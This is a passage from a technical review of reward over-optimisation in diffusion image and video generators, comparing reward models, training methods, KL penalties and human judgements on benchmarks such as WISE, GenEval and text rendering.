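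Some faults appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and a prompt for a person to the right of a bear produced a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call these structural artifacts and regard them as a blind spot that the rewards share.

It is less clear that reward training caused them. Hong and colleagues also measured faithfulness on EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a fine-tuned vision-language model judges whether the content of an image is plausible. The untrained 1B model scored 0.764, and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. At 7B, the base model scored 0.869 and the trained versions between 0.854 and 0.896. HPS training lowered faithfulness slightly at both sizes, while detector training raised it slightly. These small changes fit the view that Janus-Pro already produced artifacts and that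 the rewards failed to remove them. (The 7B scores for the detector alone and for HPS plus the detector are identical to four decimal places, with and without a further reward, so one pair may be a copying error.)

### Which image does each reward prefer?

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but humans judged that only one contained an artifact. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

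| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

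MANIQA, like DeQA, predicts technical image quality. With 202 pairs, random guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score was 2.4 standard errors below 50%, which suggests that it tends to rate images with artifacts slightly higher. The test did not include PickScore.

The covariance identity shows why a reward near 50% can't prevent artifacts. For one prompt, let p be the share of images with an artifact, and let a(x) be 1 for such an image and 0 for a clean one. Stronger optimisation changes p at the rate

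dp/dλ = Cov(R, a) = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ is the mean reward of images with artifacts and m₀ that of clean images. Artifacts become rarer only when they cost reward on average. If a reward model picks the clean image half the time, m₁ and m₀ are usually close, and the generator can raise its score without drawing better hands. Accuracy counts wins but ignores margins, so the link between accuracy and the two means isn't exact.

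Each reward's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how optimising it would change the share of images with artifacts. Suppose that half of the images have artifacts at first, that the scores of images with and without artifacts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that optimisation raises the mean score within each group by two standard deviations. At the 53% accuracy of HPS, the share would fall only from 50% to about 45%. It would fall to 21% at ImageReward's 68% and to 8% at ArtifactReward's 80%, but rise to 64% at the aesthetic score's 42%.

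The detector and ORM have a different weakness. The detector gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs, presumably because it could recognise the objects despite the damage. Under GRPO, the method Jiang and colleagues used, equal scores do not train the model to favour the clean image. When the detector's scores differed, the clean image scored higher in 46 of 59 pairs.

**ArtifactReward** is the team's own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no":

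R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The team improved the wording of the question without changing the model's weights. An automatic procedure collected images the model had misclassified, generated criticisms of the current wording, and produced revised versions. It kept the best versions and repeated the cycle. One optimised question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors as things to look for, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

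This required only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't state whether those images were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, the 80% is too optimistic, and the comparison is unfair because the other reward models weren't adapted to these artifacts.

### HPS training at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters

The team evaluated the trained generators on *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge to illustrate. For example, a picture of the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should show mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the intended content (weighted 0.7 in the overall score), realism (0.2) and aesthetic quality (0.1).

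| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |

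HPS training raised the overall score of the 1B model by 0.080 and lowered that of the 7B model by 0.017. The 1B model improved on all three grades. The 7B model gained 0.10 in aesthetics but lost 0.07 in realism and 0.02 in consistency. Aesthetics has the smallest weight in the overall score, so its gain didn't make up for the two losses.

In the 1B results, a fall in a held-out score on the earlier training curves did not reliably predict a fall in the corresponding WISE grade. Training on HPS lowered the detector and ORM scores, but GPT-4o's consistency grade rose from 0.242 to 0.296. Training on the detector lowered HPS and the aesthetic score, but GPT-4o's aesthetic grade rose. The prompts differ between the two evaluations, and GPT-4o may recognise the intended object more easily in a cleaner picture.

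A weak generator may have more to gain from a preference reward, which could explain the contrast between the sizes. In the 1B model's output, a higher HPS may often go with a better-drawn picture, so the covariance between HPS and realism is positive. The 7B model already produces better pictures, and the remaining ways to raise HPS may mostly involve stronger colour and more dramatic light. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies predicts the same contrast.

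HPS may give higher scores to a certain look that is more realistic than a poor generator's output but less realistic than a good one's. The realism grades are consistent with this. HPS training raised the 1B model to 0.452 and lowered the 7B model to 0.475, so the two ended much closer together than they started. The other rewards also produced smaller gains at 7B, but only HPS reduced the overall score.

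Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Each result seems to come from one training run, and the same number of steps may amount to stronger optimisation in one model than in the other. Hong and colleagues also don't state which step of each run they evaluated, which matters for HPS because of the collapse after step 1,200. The overall loss at 7B is only 0.017. If scores for single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, the difference between two generators has a standard error of about 0.013. The overall loss could then easily be chance, while the realism loss of 0.07 would be over five times its standard error.

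LMM4LMM, a benchmark with two other fine-tuned judges, showed the same reversal. HPS training raised the 1B model's total from 0.911 to 0.931 and lowered the 7B model's from 0.981 to 0.956. Most of the 7B model's drop was in prompt match.

The disagreement over the 7B base score is a more serious problem. Niu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both report 0.35 for Janus-Pro-7B on WISE, while Hong and colleagues report 0.469. If 0.35 is the right baseline, HPS training improved the 7B model's WISE score and the reversal disappears. The reported scores are much closer for the 1B base model (0.26 and 0.278) and for T2I-R1, the 7B generator that Jiang and colleagues trained on several rewards (0.54 in their own evaluation and 0.516 in Hong and colleagues').

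The higher baseline could have an innocent explanation, such as a different way of prompting the base model. WISE scores are very sensitive to prompting. Janus-Pro-7B rose from 0.35 to 0.71 when Niu and colleagues rewrote the prompts to name the intended object directly. If Hong and colleagues prompted the base and trained models the same way, their comparison is fair even though their baseline differs from the published score.

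Janus-Pro-7B is also not a strong generator by current standards. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 0.62 and GPT-Image-1 at 0.80 under the original WISE protocol. If the explanation based on generator strength is right, HPSv2 training should harm the realism of models like these even more, but the Janus-Pro experiments don't test that.

### Adding the detector or ArtifactReward

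Training on HPS plus the detector gave the highest overall WISE score of the four rewards at both sizes. At 7B, the combination raised consistency from 0.434 to 0.478, whereas HPS alone lowered it to 0.416 and the detector alone raised it only to 0.445. The two rewards may complement each other because HPS can rank images that the detector scores equally, while the detector gives lower scores to attractive images with missing objects. Hong and colleagues describe the combination as only a partial remedy, since the images still had artifacts and too much colour, but on WISE it avoided the loss of realism that HPS alone caused at 7B.

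The team then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table shows how the WISE grades changed compared with training on that reward alone.

| Training reward before the addition | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | +0.125 | −0.065 | +0.021 | +0.186 | −0.072 | +0.037 |
| Detector | +0.145 | +0.067 | +0.053 | +0.113 | +0.003 | +0.025 |
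| ORM | +0.085 | +0.004 | +0.026 | +0.056 | −0.014 | +0.027 |
| HPS + detector | +0.096 | −0.075 | +0.022 | +0.077 | −0.088 | +0.006 |

Realism rose in every case, most for HPS at 7B, where it went from 0.475 to 0.661. That generator's overall score also rose above the base model's. Aesthetics clearly fell only where HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues expected this trade-off because ArtifactReward reduces the exaggerated colours that HPS encourages. Even after the loss, aesthetics remained above the base model's level at both sizes.

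At 7B, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector made little difference. The overall WISE score rose by 0.006, and the LMM4LMM total fell from 1.0156 to 1.0152. Faithfulness on EvalAlign improved much more than on any of the original rewards. For the HPS-trained generators, it rose from 0.757 to 0.930 at 1B and from 0.854 to 1.068 at 7B.

These gains would be more convincing if people had compared the images. The judges on all three benchmarks are vision-language models, like ArtifactReward, and may overlook the same faults. ArtifactReward still preferred the damaged image in 39 of the 202 pairs and stayed frozen during training, so longer training could teach a generator to produce the kinds of artifacts that ArtifactReward misses.

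## Stable Diffusion trained on an aesthetic score: how far is too far

Two developers who stop the same training run at different points can reach opposite conclusions about its reward. On Wan2.1, for example, motion rose above the base model's level and then collapsed within a few hundred steps. To detect such a reversal, a developer needs to measure how far training has gone and track a score that training did not use.

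### The curves from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the turn for language models. They let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the team then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

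best of n samples: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under both formulas the gold score rises and then falls, as quality did in the invented example with exploits. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n score peaks at half the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at 1/e of that distance, or about 37%. A developer using reinforcement learning who notices trouble only when quality is back at the base model's level has therefore gone nearly three times as far as the peak.

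A developer can't use the formulas alone to decide when to stop training, because fitting a and b requires the gold score. If people replace the gold model, the developer has to collect new judgements from them throughout training.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one reward and scored the results on others. It took a training reward that kept rising while the others fell as a sign of over-optimisation. The paper also proposed a method called TDPO, in which a second network estimates a reward for each denoising step, and a variant, TDPO-R, that periodically resets the most active neurons in that network.

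### Seven methods at an aesthetic score of about 6

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the cross-reward test to seven training methods. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with each method, stopped each run when the score approached 6.0, and compared the resulting models on twelve other measures. Seven of those measures appear below.

| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | FID | LPIPS | NIQE |
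|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.280 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 | 4.131 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.266 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.15 | 0.601 | 6.967 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.271 | 0.793 | 0.242 | 63.31 | 0.643 | 4.795 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.276 | 0.829 | 0.240 | 72.37 | 0.640 | 5.003 |
| B2Diff | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.279 | 0.965 | 0.241 | 53.32 | 0.647 | 5.652 |
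| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.273 | 0.723 | 0.244 | 74.25 | 0.548 | 5.030 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.261 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 6.050 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.278 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.36 | 0.653 | 4.272 |

CLIPScore is plain CLIP's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt. FID measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. The base model has no FID, so the reference set was presumably the base model's own images. LPIPS measures how much images differ from one another, so higher means more variety. NIQE estimates distortion, so lower is better. SGPO is the team's own method.

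HPSv2 fell under all seven methods, by 0.001 to 0.019. HPS also fell when VideoCrafter2 was trained on the aesthetic score plus ViCLIP. PickScore fell under four methods and rose under three, even with the same generator, the same reward and nearly the same gain. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these changes imply that the chance of a person preferring the trained output ranges from 43% (DDPO) to 57% (SGPO).

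TDPO had the lowest HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIPScore and variety of the seven, and the highest FID. Its PickScore, however, was slightly above the base model's, so a developer who checked only that held-out score would have found nothing wrong. This is a poor result for a method designed to reduce over-optimisation, although Yan and colleagues list TDPO, not TDPO-R.

PickScore and HPSv2 correlate at only 0.16 across the seven trained generators, compared with 0.87 across the four VideoCrafter2 generators. Seven points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they don't support substituting one score for the other.

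### Why compare methods at equal reward

Comparing methods after the same number of training steps favours slow ones, because a method that barely changes the generator also barely damages it. In a separate experiment by Yan and colleagues, with PickScore as the training reward, SGPO took 6.6 hours to reach a score of 22.2 and the unmodified baseline took 10.4 hours. If the team had stopped both after 6.6 hours, the baseline would have had a lower reward and probably less damage. Comparing the methods at equal reward shows how much each one lowers the other scores for the same gain.

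The closed form for the best generator gives a further reason. Let p_λ be the optimal generator at optimisation strength λ, and let p be any other generator with the same mean reward. Then

KL(p ‖ p₀) = KL(p ‖ p_λ) + λ · E[R] − log Z(λ).

The last two terms are the same for both generators, so p_λ reaches this reward with the smallest possible KL distance from the base model p₀. Any further distance, KL(p ‖ p_λ), is unnecessary for reaching that reward. If all seven methods had followed the formula exactly, they would have produced the same distribution of images at an aesthetic score of 6.0, with the same HPSv2 score and variety.

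For the same aesthetic gain, the seven methods strayed clearly different distances from the base model. FID, a rough measure of that distance, ranged from 49 to 101. The methods that strayed furthest lost the most HPSv2. The correlation between FID and HPSv2 is −0.92, and unrelated values would produce one this strong only about 0.3% of the time. The correlation between FID and PickScore is much weaker, at −0.28.

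The reward gains aren't exactly matched. TDPO gained 0.558 on the aesthetic score and SGPO gained 0.453, which could explain part of TDPO's larger drop in HPSv2. But scaling that drop down in proportion still leaves about 0.015, far more than SGPO's 0.002. A bigger weakness is that the comparison table has no error bars. Comparing the methods at one reward level also can't show whether their ranking holds at another.

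Yan and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at higher aesthetic scores. SGPO's other scores held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then declined slightly. The team attributes the decline to unavoidable over-optimisation and reports that SGPO stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. The turning point near 7 may not apply to the ModelScope generator that Prabhudesai and colleagues trained slightly past that score, because ModelScope started from a lower aesthetic score and makes video.

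### Why SGPO loses less

SGPO adds a different reward for each stage of denoising to DDPO. In the early steps it rewards movement away from the initial noise. In the middle steps it uses the aesthetic score, plus a bonus for varied changes that bring the image closer to the prompt. In the late steps the reward is

−½ · ‖x̂₀ − x₀ᵖʳᵉ‖²,

where x̂₀ is the clean image that the generator currently predicts and x₀ᵖʳᵉ is the base model's output for the same prompt.

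Yan and colleagues blame reward hacking on the usual practice of applying the final image's reward to every denoising step. They argue that early steps have little connection with the final score, and that repeating the same reward encourages shortcuts. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Reward Score Matching*, where they prove that the usual practice estimates the correct direction for each step without bias. The estimate is noisy, especially at some steps, but noise alone doesn't favour exploits over good images.

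The late-stage reward is a simpler explanation. It penalizes the generator for departing from the base model's images, much as a KL penalty does, so it directly limits the drift that accompanied drops in HPSv2. It also means FID was not fully held out for SGPO. When the team removed this stage in an experiment with PickScore as the reward, CLIPScore fell from 0.244 to 0.241, but they did not report HPSv2 or FID for that version.

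People preferred SGPO's images in a user study of PickScore training on two newer generators, SDXL and FLUX, but nobody judged the images from the aesthetic comparison.

### What a KL penalty changes

Comparing DPOK with DDPO gives some indication of the effect of a KL penalty, which only DPOK has. At almost the same aesthetic score, DPOK had an FID of 63 compared with DDPO's 95, and its HPSv2 and PickScore were higher. Its LPIPS was 0.643, close to the base model's 0.646, while DDPO's fell to 0.601. However, DPOK had a lower ImageReward, at 0.793 compared with DDPO's 0.897. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain all of these differences.

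Flow-GRPO (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. The reward was GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The run without a penalty also scored high, but its image quality fell on other prompts. With a well-chosen penalty, quality stayed close to the base model's, though training took longer.

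These results can be reconciled with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. They concluded that the penalty acted much like stopping early. Their penalised models reached a higher training reward at the same distance, so they reached the same reward at a shorter distance. Past the peak of the gold curve, quality falls as distance grows, so a comparison at equal training reward can favour the penalised run even if the penalty doesn't change the curve.

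### SDXL with a weak penalty

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) trained SDXL at six penalty strengths. It used Diffusion-DPO on the Pick-a-Pic choices, so training used no reward model. The table gives average scores on 500 prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100 to match the scale used for the other generators.

| Penalty strength β | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
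| 10,000 | 23.08 | 0.2903 | 0.3752 |
| 8,000 | 23.12 | 0.2910 | 0.3751 |
| 5,000 | 23.11 | 0.2916 | 0.3763 |
| 2,000 | 23.13 | 0.2921 | 0.3752 |
| 1,000 | 23.14 | 0.2919 | 0.3757 |
| 500 | 22.73 | 0.2869 | 0.3628 |

These values of β aren't comparable to the much smaller β of 1 or 0.1 in the earlier examples, because Diffusion-DPO multiplies β by a denoising error that has its own scale.

Reducing the penalty β from 10,000 to 1,000 raised PickScore by only 0.06. Reducing it further to 500 lowered PickScore by 0.41, and HPSv2 and CLIP also fell. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would prefer the output at β = 1,000 to the output at β = 500 about 60% of the time. PickScore therefore changes little over a wide range of β and then drops steeply, so a developer who lowers the penalty gradually gets little warning.

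PickScore fell even though it was trained on the same collection of human choices as the generator, which makes it about the closest thing to a training reward in this experiment. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that new images will score well, even on a model trained on the same preferences.

Manujith and colleagues also compared weakly penalised generators with the one trained at β = 2,000, which they treat as healthy. The FID between each generator's images and the healthy one's was 50 at β = 750, 62 at β = 500 and 73 at β = 250. Part of each value may be sampling error, because FID tends to be inflated for small samples and they used 1,000 prompts. The increase as β falls is more informative than the values themselves, and it reflects the changes in colour and contrast that the team describes as reward hacking. They assigned the labels "mildly", "moderately" and "severely" hacked themselves,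 without human ratings.

Training SDXL at one penalty strength took about 336 GPU hours, which makes a search for the best β expensive. DeRaDiff avoids most of that cost by mixing the base model and one fine-tuned model during sampling. It follows from the closed form that a generator with the stronger penalty β/w is proportional to

p_base^(1 − w) · p_tuned^w,

for w between 0 and 1. Applying this to each denoising step gives a simple rule when both models add the same amount of noise: take a weighted average of their two predictions, with weight w on the fine-tuned model. To imitate β = 2,000 with the model trained at β = 500, w is 0.25. This reduced the FID from the β = 2,000 images from 62 to 47.

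The approximation is accurate enough to find the steep drop but perhaps not the best point above it. When it started from the β = 2,000 model, its PickScore estimates for stronger penalties were off by up to 0.14%, while the real scores from β = 2,000 to β = 10,000 differ by only about 0.2%. It also overestimated the damage from a weaker penalty, giving 22.43 at β = 500 when the real score was 22.73.

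### When the clipping rule fails

GRPO's clipping rule limits each update, but *GRPO-Guard* (2025) argues that it often fails to restrain the updates that lead to over-optimisation. The reason lies in ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. Each step draws its result from a normal distribution. If an update moves the mean of that distribution by m standard deviations, then for samples from the older version

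log ρ = m · z − m²/2,

where z is a standard normal value. The average of log ρ is −m²/2, so most ratios are below one. With m = 1, ρ exceeds one in 31% of samples, and with m = 2 in only 16%.

For images that score above their group's average, clipping takes effect only when the ratio ρ exceeds 1 + η. Few ratios get that high because they are shifted downward, so training keeps reinforcing those images. For images below the average, clipping takes effect when ρ falls below 1 − η, which happens much more often. Clipping therefore restrains training least where the reward is highest, which is where exploits appear. GRPO-Guard reports that the training reward then keeps rising while image quality and prompt match get much worse.

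GRPO-Guard, as Lee and colleagues describe it, subtracts the average from log ρ and multiplies the result by the step's noise level, so that the same band restrains every denoising step to a similar degree. It also changes the weight of each step according to its length. This makes the pace of training more even but doesn't limit the total distance from the base model.

### Variety has no peak

Variety seems to decline from the start of training, even while preference scores are still rising. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues tracked a generator's images during GRPO training by representing each one as a vector from DreamSim, a network that measures visual similarity. The region the vectors covered shrank steadily as training continued. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, all seven methods scored below the base model on the Inception Score and another measure of diversity, although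 a third, LPIPS, rose slightly under two of them.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, DRIFT, makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a half with similar rewards, so that a few extreme rewards can't dominate the update. It adds random noise to the encoded prompt, more in the early denoising steps than in the late ones. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group.

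At equal reward, DRIFT's diversity was 4% to 81% higher than that of other methods, and at equal diversity, its alignment with the training objective was 14% to 56% higher. The ranges are wide because they cover several rewards and competing methods. The comparison at equal diversity is useful to a developer who has decided how much variety an application needs, such as one where users choose from several candidate images.

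### A milder case on GenEval

High scores don't always come with severe damage. Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.97, using an estimated fifth of the training compute of the earlier method TempFlow-GRPO. Their additional evaluations suggest that the gain did not come from more aggressive reward hacking. They add that their changes do not eliminate hacking or make training robust to a faulty reward.

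The team took TempFlow-GRPO's GenEval curve from a published figure instead of rerunning the method, so they could not make the most relevant comparison, which is how far the two generators had moved from the base model at the same score.

A possible reason for a milder effect is that GenEval scores depend mainly on which objects appear and where, which denoising settles early. Lee and colleagues concentrated their computation on those early steps for GenEval. The late steps, which add texture and colour, may change less than they do under an aesthetic reward. This is a hypothesis, since training on the early steps also affects the late ones. GenEval also measures little of how images look, so people's judgements of GenEval-trained versions of FLUX.1 are a more direct test.

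### Choosing a stopping point

The covariance identity suggests a warning sign that appears before a held-out score falls. Dividing the rate of change of a held-out score S by that of the training reward R gives

dE[S] / dE[R] = Cov(R, S) / Var(R).

This is the slope of a line fitted to S against R among the generator's current outputs for one prompt. GRPO generates a group of images for every prompt, so a developer only needs to score them on S as well and average the covariance over many groups. When the slope approaches zero, S is close to its peak. In the invented example, the covariance between reward and quality was close to zero shortly before quality began to fall.

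The slope can mislead for the same reasons as the identity, and errors in S also affect it, as the TDPO result shows for PickScore. Plotting several held-out scores against the training reward for saved versions of the generator is more reliable, and having people compare those versions would be better still.

The limit found for one reward is a poor guide to the limit for another. Converting each gain into standard deviations of the base model's scores would put the rewards on a common scale, but the limit would still depend on how easily the generator can produce the exploits specific to each reward model. A gain that is safe for one reward may be too large for another whose exploits are easier to produce.

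Even for one reward, the limit depends on the training method. DDPO lost more than six times as much HPSv2 as SGPO for each point of aesthetic gain, so stopping at an aesthetic score of 6.0 was much worse with DDPO. The limit can also depend on how many denoising steps the finished generator runs. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows sample images from SD-Turbo, a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, after DDPO training on PickScore. With few steps, these images were blurrier than the original model's. The samples are only illustrations, but they suggest that a developer should check a stopping point with the number of denoising steps users will run.

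## FLUX.1 trained on an object-placement test and judged by people

Most held-out scores come from networks that have their own faults, so they can't show whether people would find a generator's output worse after training. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people judge images from FLUX.1-dev, the generator whose images became over-saturated under HPSv2 training. They fine-tuned the generator on two rule-based rewards. One is based on GenEval's checks of the requested objects, and the other tests whether the image contains a requested text, correctly spelled. The raters saw only images from the text-rendering runs, so the evidence on the GenEval runs comes from automatic scores and sample images.

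### How GenEval checks an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts built from templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]". The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. The objects belong to the 80 categories of COCO, a dataset of labelled photographs, and a detector trained on COCO finds and outlines them in the generated image.

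For counting, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number in the prompt. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. For colour, it crops the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The overall score is the average pass rate across the six tasks.

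In a study of 1,200 images, GenEval's judgements matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. GenEval made mistakes on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art.

A pass-or-fail mark gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every image in a group fails. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore use a version with partial credit for training, and Wang and colleagues follow their setup. For counting, the reward is

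r = 1 − |N − N*| / N*,

where N is the number of objects found and N* the number requested. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colour and position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. The text-rendering reward is

r = max(1 − e / L, 0),

where L is the number of characters requested and e the smallest number of single-character edits that would correct the text. One wrong letter in "speed" earns 0.8.

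### What a checkable reward can miss

A person can check a GenEval result by, for example, counting the giraffes in the picture. A PickScore of 22 is much harder to check because a preference model combines appearance and prompt match into one number with no explicit rule. But a checkable reward still depends on networks that can misidentify objects, and it measures only what its rule covers, so a crude giraffe on a blank background can earn full marks.

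The detector's mistakes matter more with newer generators. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 annotations of images made from GenEval's prompts. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.8, close to the annotators' 42.5. But it gave FLUX.1-dev 62.9, compared with the annotators' 73.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4, compared with their 93.1. *EPIC* (2026) reports a more recent audit in which GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had rejected, although GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge.

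FLUX.1-dev therefore already made many correct images that GenEval failed. Training could raise its score partly by making objects easier to detect, without making the images more faithful to their prompts. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, annotators passed 95.3% of the images from FLUX.1-dev without reward training, while GenEval passed 79.6%.

### Training FLUX.1 on stored images

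Wang and colleagues developed GDRO (Group-level Direct Reward Optimization), a training method that generates 16 images per prompt with the base model, scores them once, and trains on groups of six drawn from them. Flow-GRPO instead generates new images throughout training, which takes up most of the training time.

For each image x, it calculates

s(x) = −β · (error of the fine-tuned model − error of the base model),

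where the error is the squared error in the predicted velocity. Flow-DPO uses the same comparison, and a higher s means that the fine-tuned model has made the image more probable. GDRO then turns the rewards of the k images in a group into target shares:

qᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The constant τ sets how much of the share goes to the image with the highest reward. With τ = 0.05, as in the main experiments, two images with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Training pushes the shares calculated from s towards these targets. It then leaves out the image with the highest reward and repeats this with the rest until one is left. With two images and τ close to zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

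This loss depends only on differences within the group, so it can fall even if the generator becomes less likely to make each of the images. The team observed that even the best image became less probable, though more slowly than the worst, and quality suffered. They added a term that keeps training the generator to predict the velocity for the best image in each group.

GDRO raised FLUX.1's GenEval score from 0.618 to 0.852 in 68 GPU hours. Flow-GRPO took 250 GPU hours to reach 0.852 and reached 0.893 after 340. Wang and colleagues don't state the strength of the KL penalty in their Flow-GRPO runs. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With a penalty, DeQA fell only to 4.01 and PickScore hardly changed.

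### What the raters chose

Twenty-one people looked at 20 groups of four images from the text-rendering task. Each group had one image from FLUX.1 without reward training, one from GDRO, and one from each of two stages of Flow-GRPO training. For each group, the raters picked one winner for text accuracy, one for prompt match and one for general quality, which gives 420 votes per question. They could declare a tie among the trained generators.

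| Generator | Text-rendering reward | Text accuracy | Prompt match | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 (base model) | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier stage | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later stage | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among trained generators | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Flow-GRPO reached much higher rewards than the base model, but raters chose its images less often for both prompt match and quality. Training did improve spelling, since the base model won only 2% of the votes on text accuracy, but most of that improvement had occurred by the time the reward reached 0.87. Raters usually saw no difference in accuracy among the trained generators, even though one had a reward of 0.95. That generator received by far the fewest votes for quality.

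The sample images suggest where the extra reward came from. In one, GDRO wrote the text correctly but at a slant, and the text-reading network gave it only 0.50. Flow-GRPO made the letters larger and straighter, which got the maximum score but pushed other content out of the picture. In another, a map with a caption became mostly a giant banner.

The size of the preference is hard to judge because people chose among four generators, and the two versions of Flow-GRPO could have split the votes of people who like their shared style. Together they won 26% of the quality votes, still fewer than the base model's 33%. On prompt match, their combined 26.4% nearly matched the base model's 26.7%. GDRO may also have taken votes from the base model, which would make these comparisons harsh on the base model. Comparing each trained generator directly with the base model would have avoided the problem.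 The team also doesn't report whether it hid the generators' names or shuffled the order of the images.

### UnifiedReward and the corrected score

Wang and colleagues then used UnifiedReward to score images from both tasks on prompt match (which it calls alignment), coherence and style, each from 1 to 5. They combined these with the training reward r in a corrected score:

corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

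For text rendering, u is the average of all three UnifiedReward scores. For GenEval, it is the average of coherence and style. The team subtracts 3 because u mostly lies between 3 and 4, and adds 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw.

| Task and generator | Reward | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: FLUX.1 | 0.584 | 3.257 | 3.762 | 3.258 | 0.449 |
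| Text: GDRO | 0.872 | 3.276 | 3.743 | 3.237 | 0.570 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.871 | 3.288 | 3.734 | 3.177 | 0.548 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO, later | 0.954 | 3.116 | 3.714 | 3.053 | 0.481 |
| GenEval: FLUX.1 | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 | 0.465 |
| GenEval: GDRO | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 | 0.515 |
| GenEval: Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 | 0.476 |
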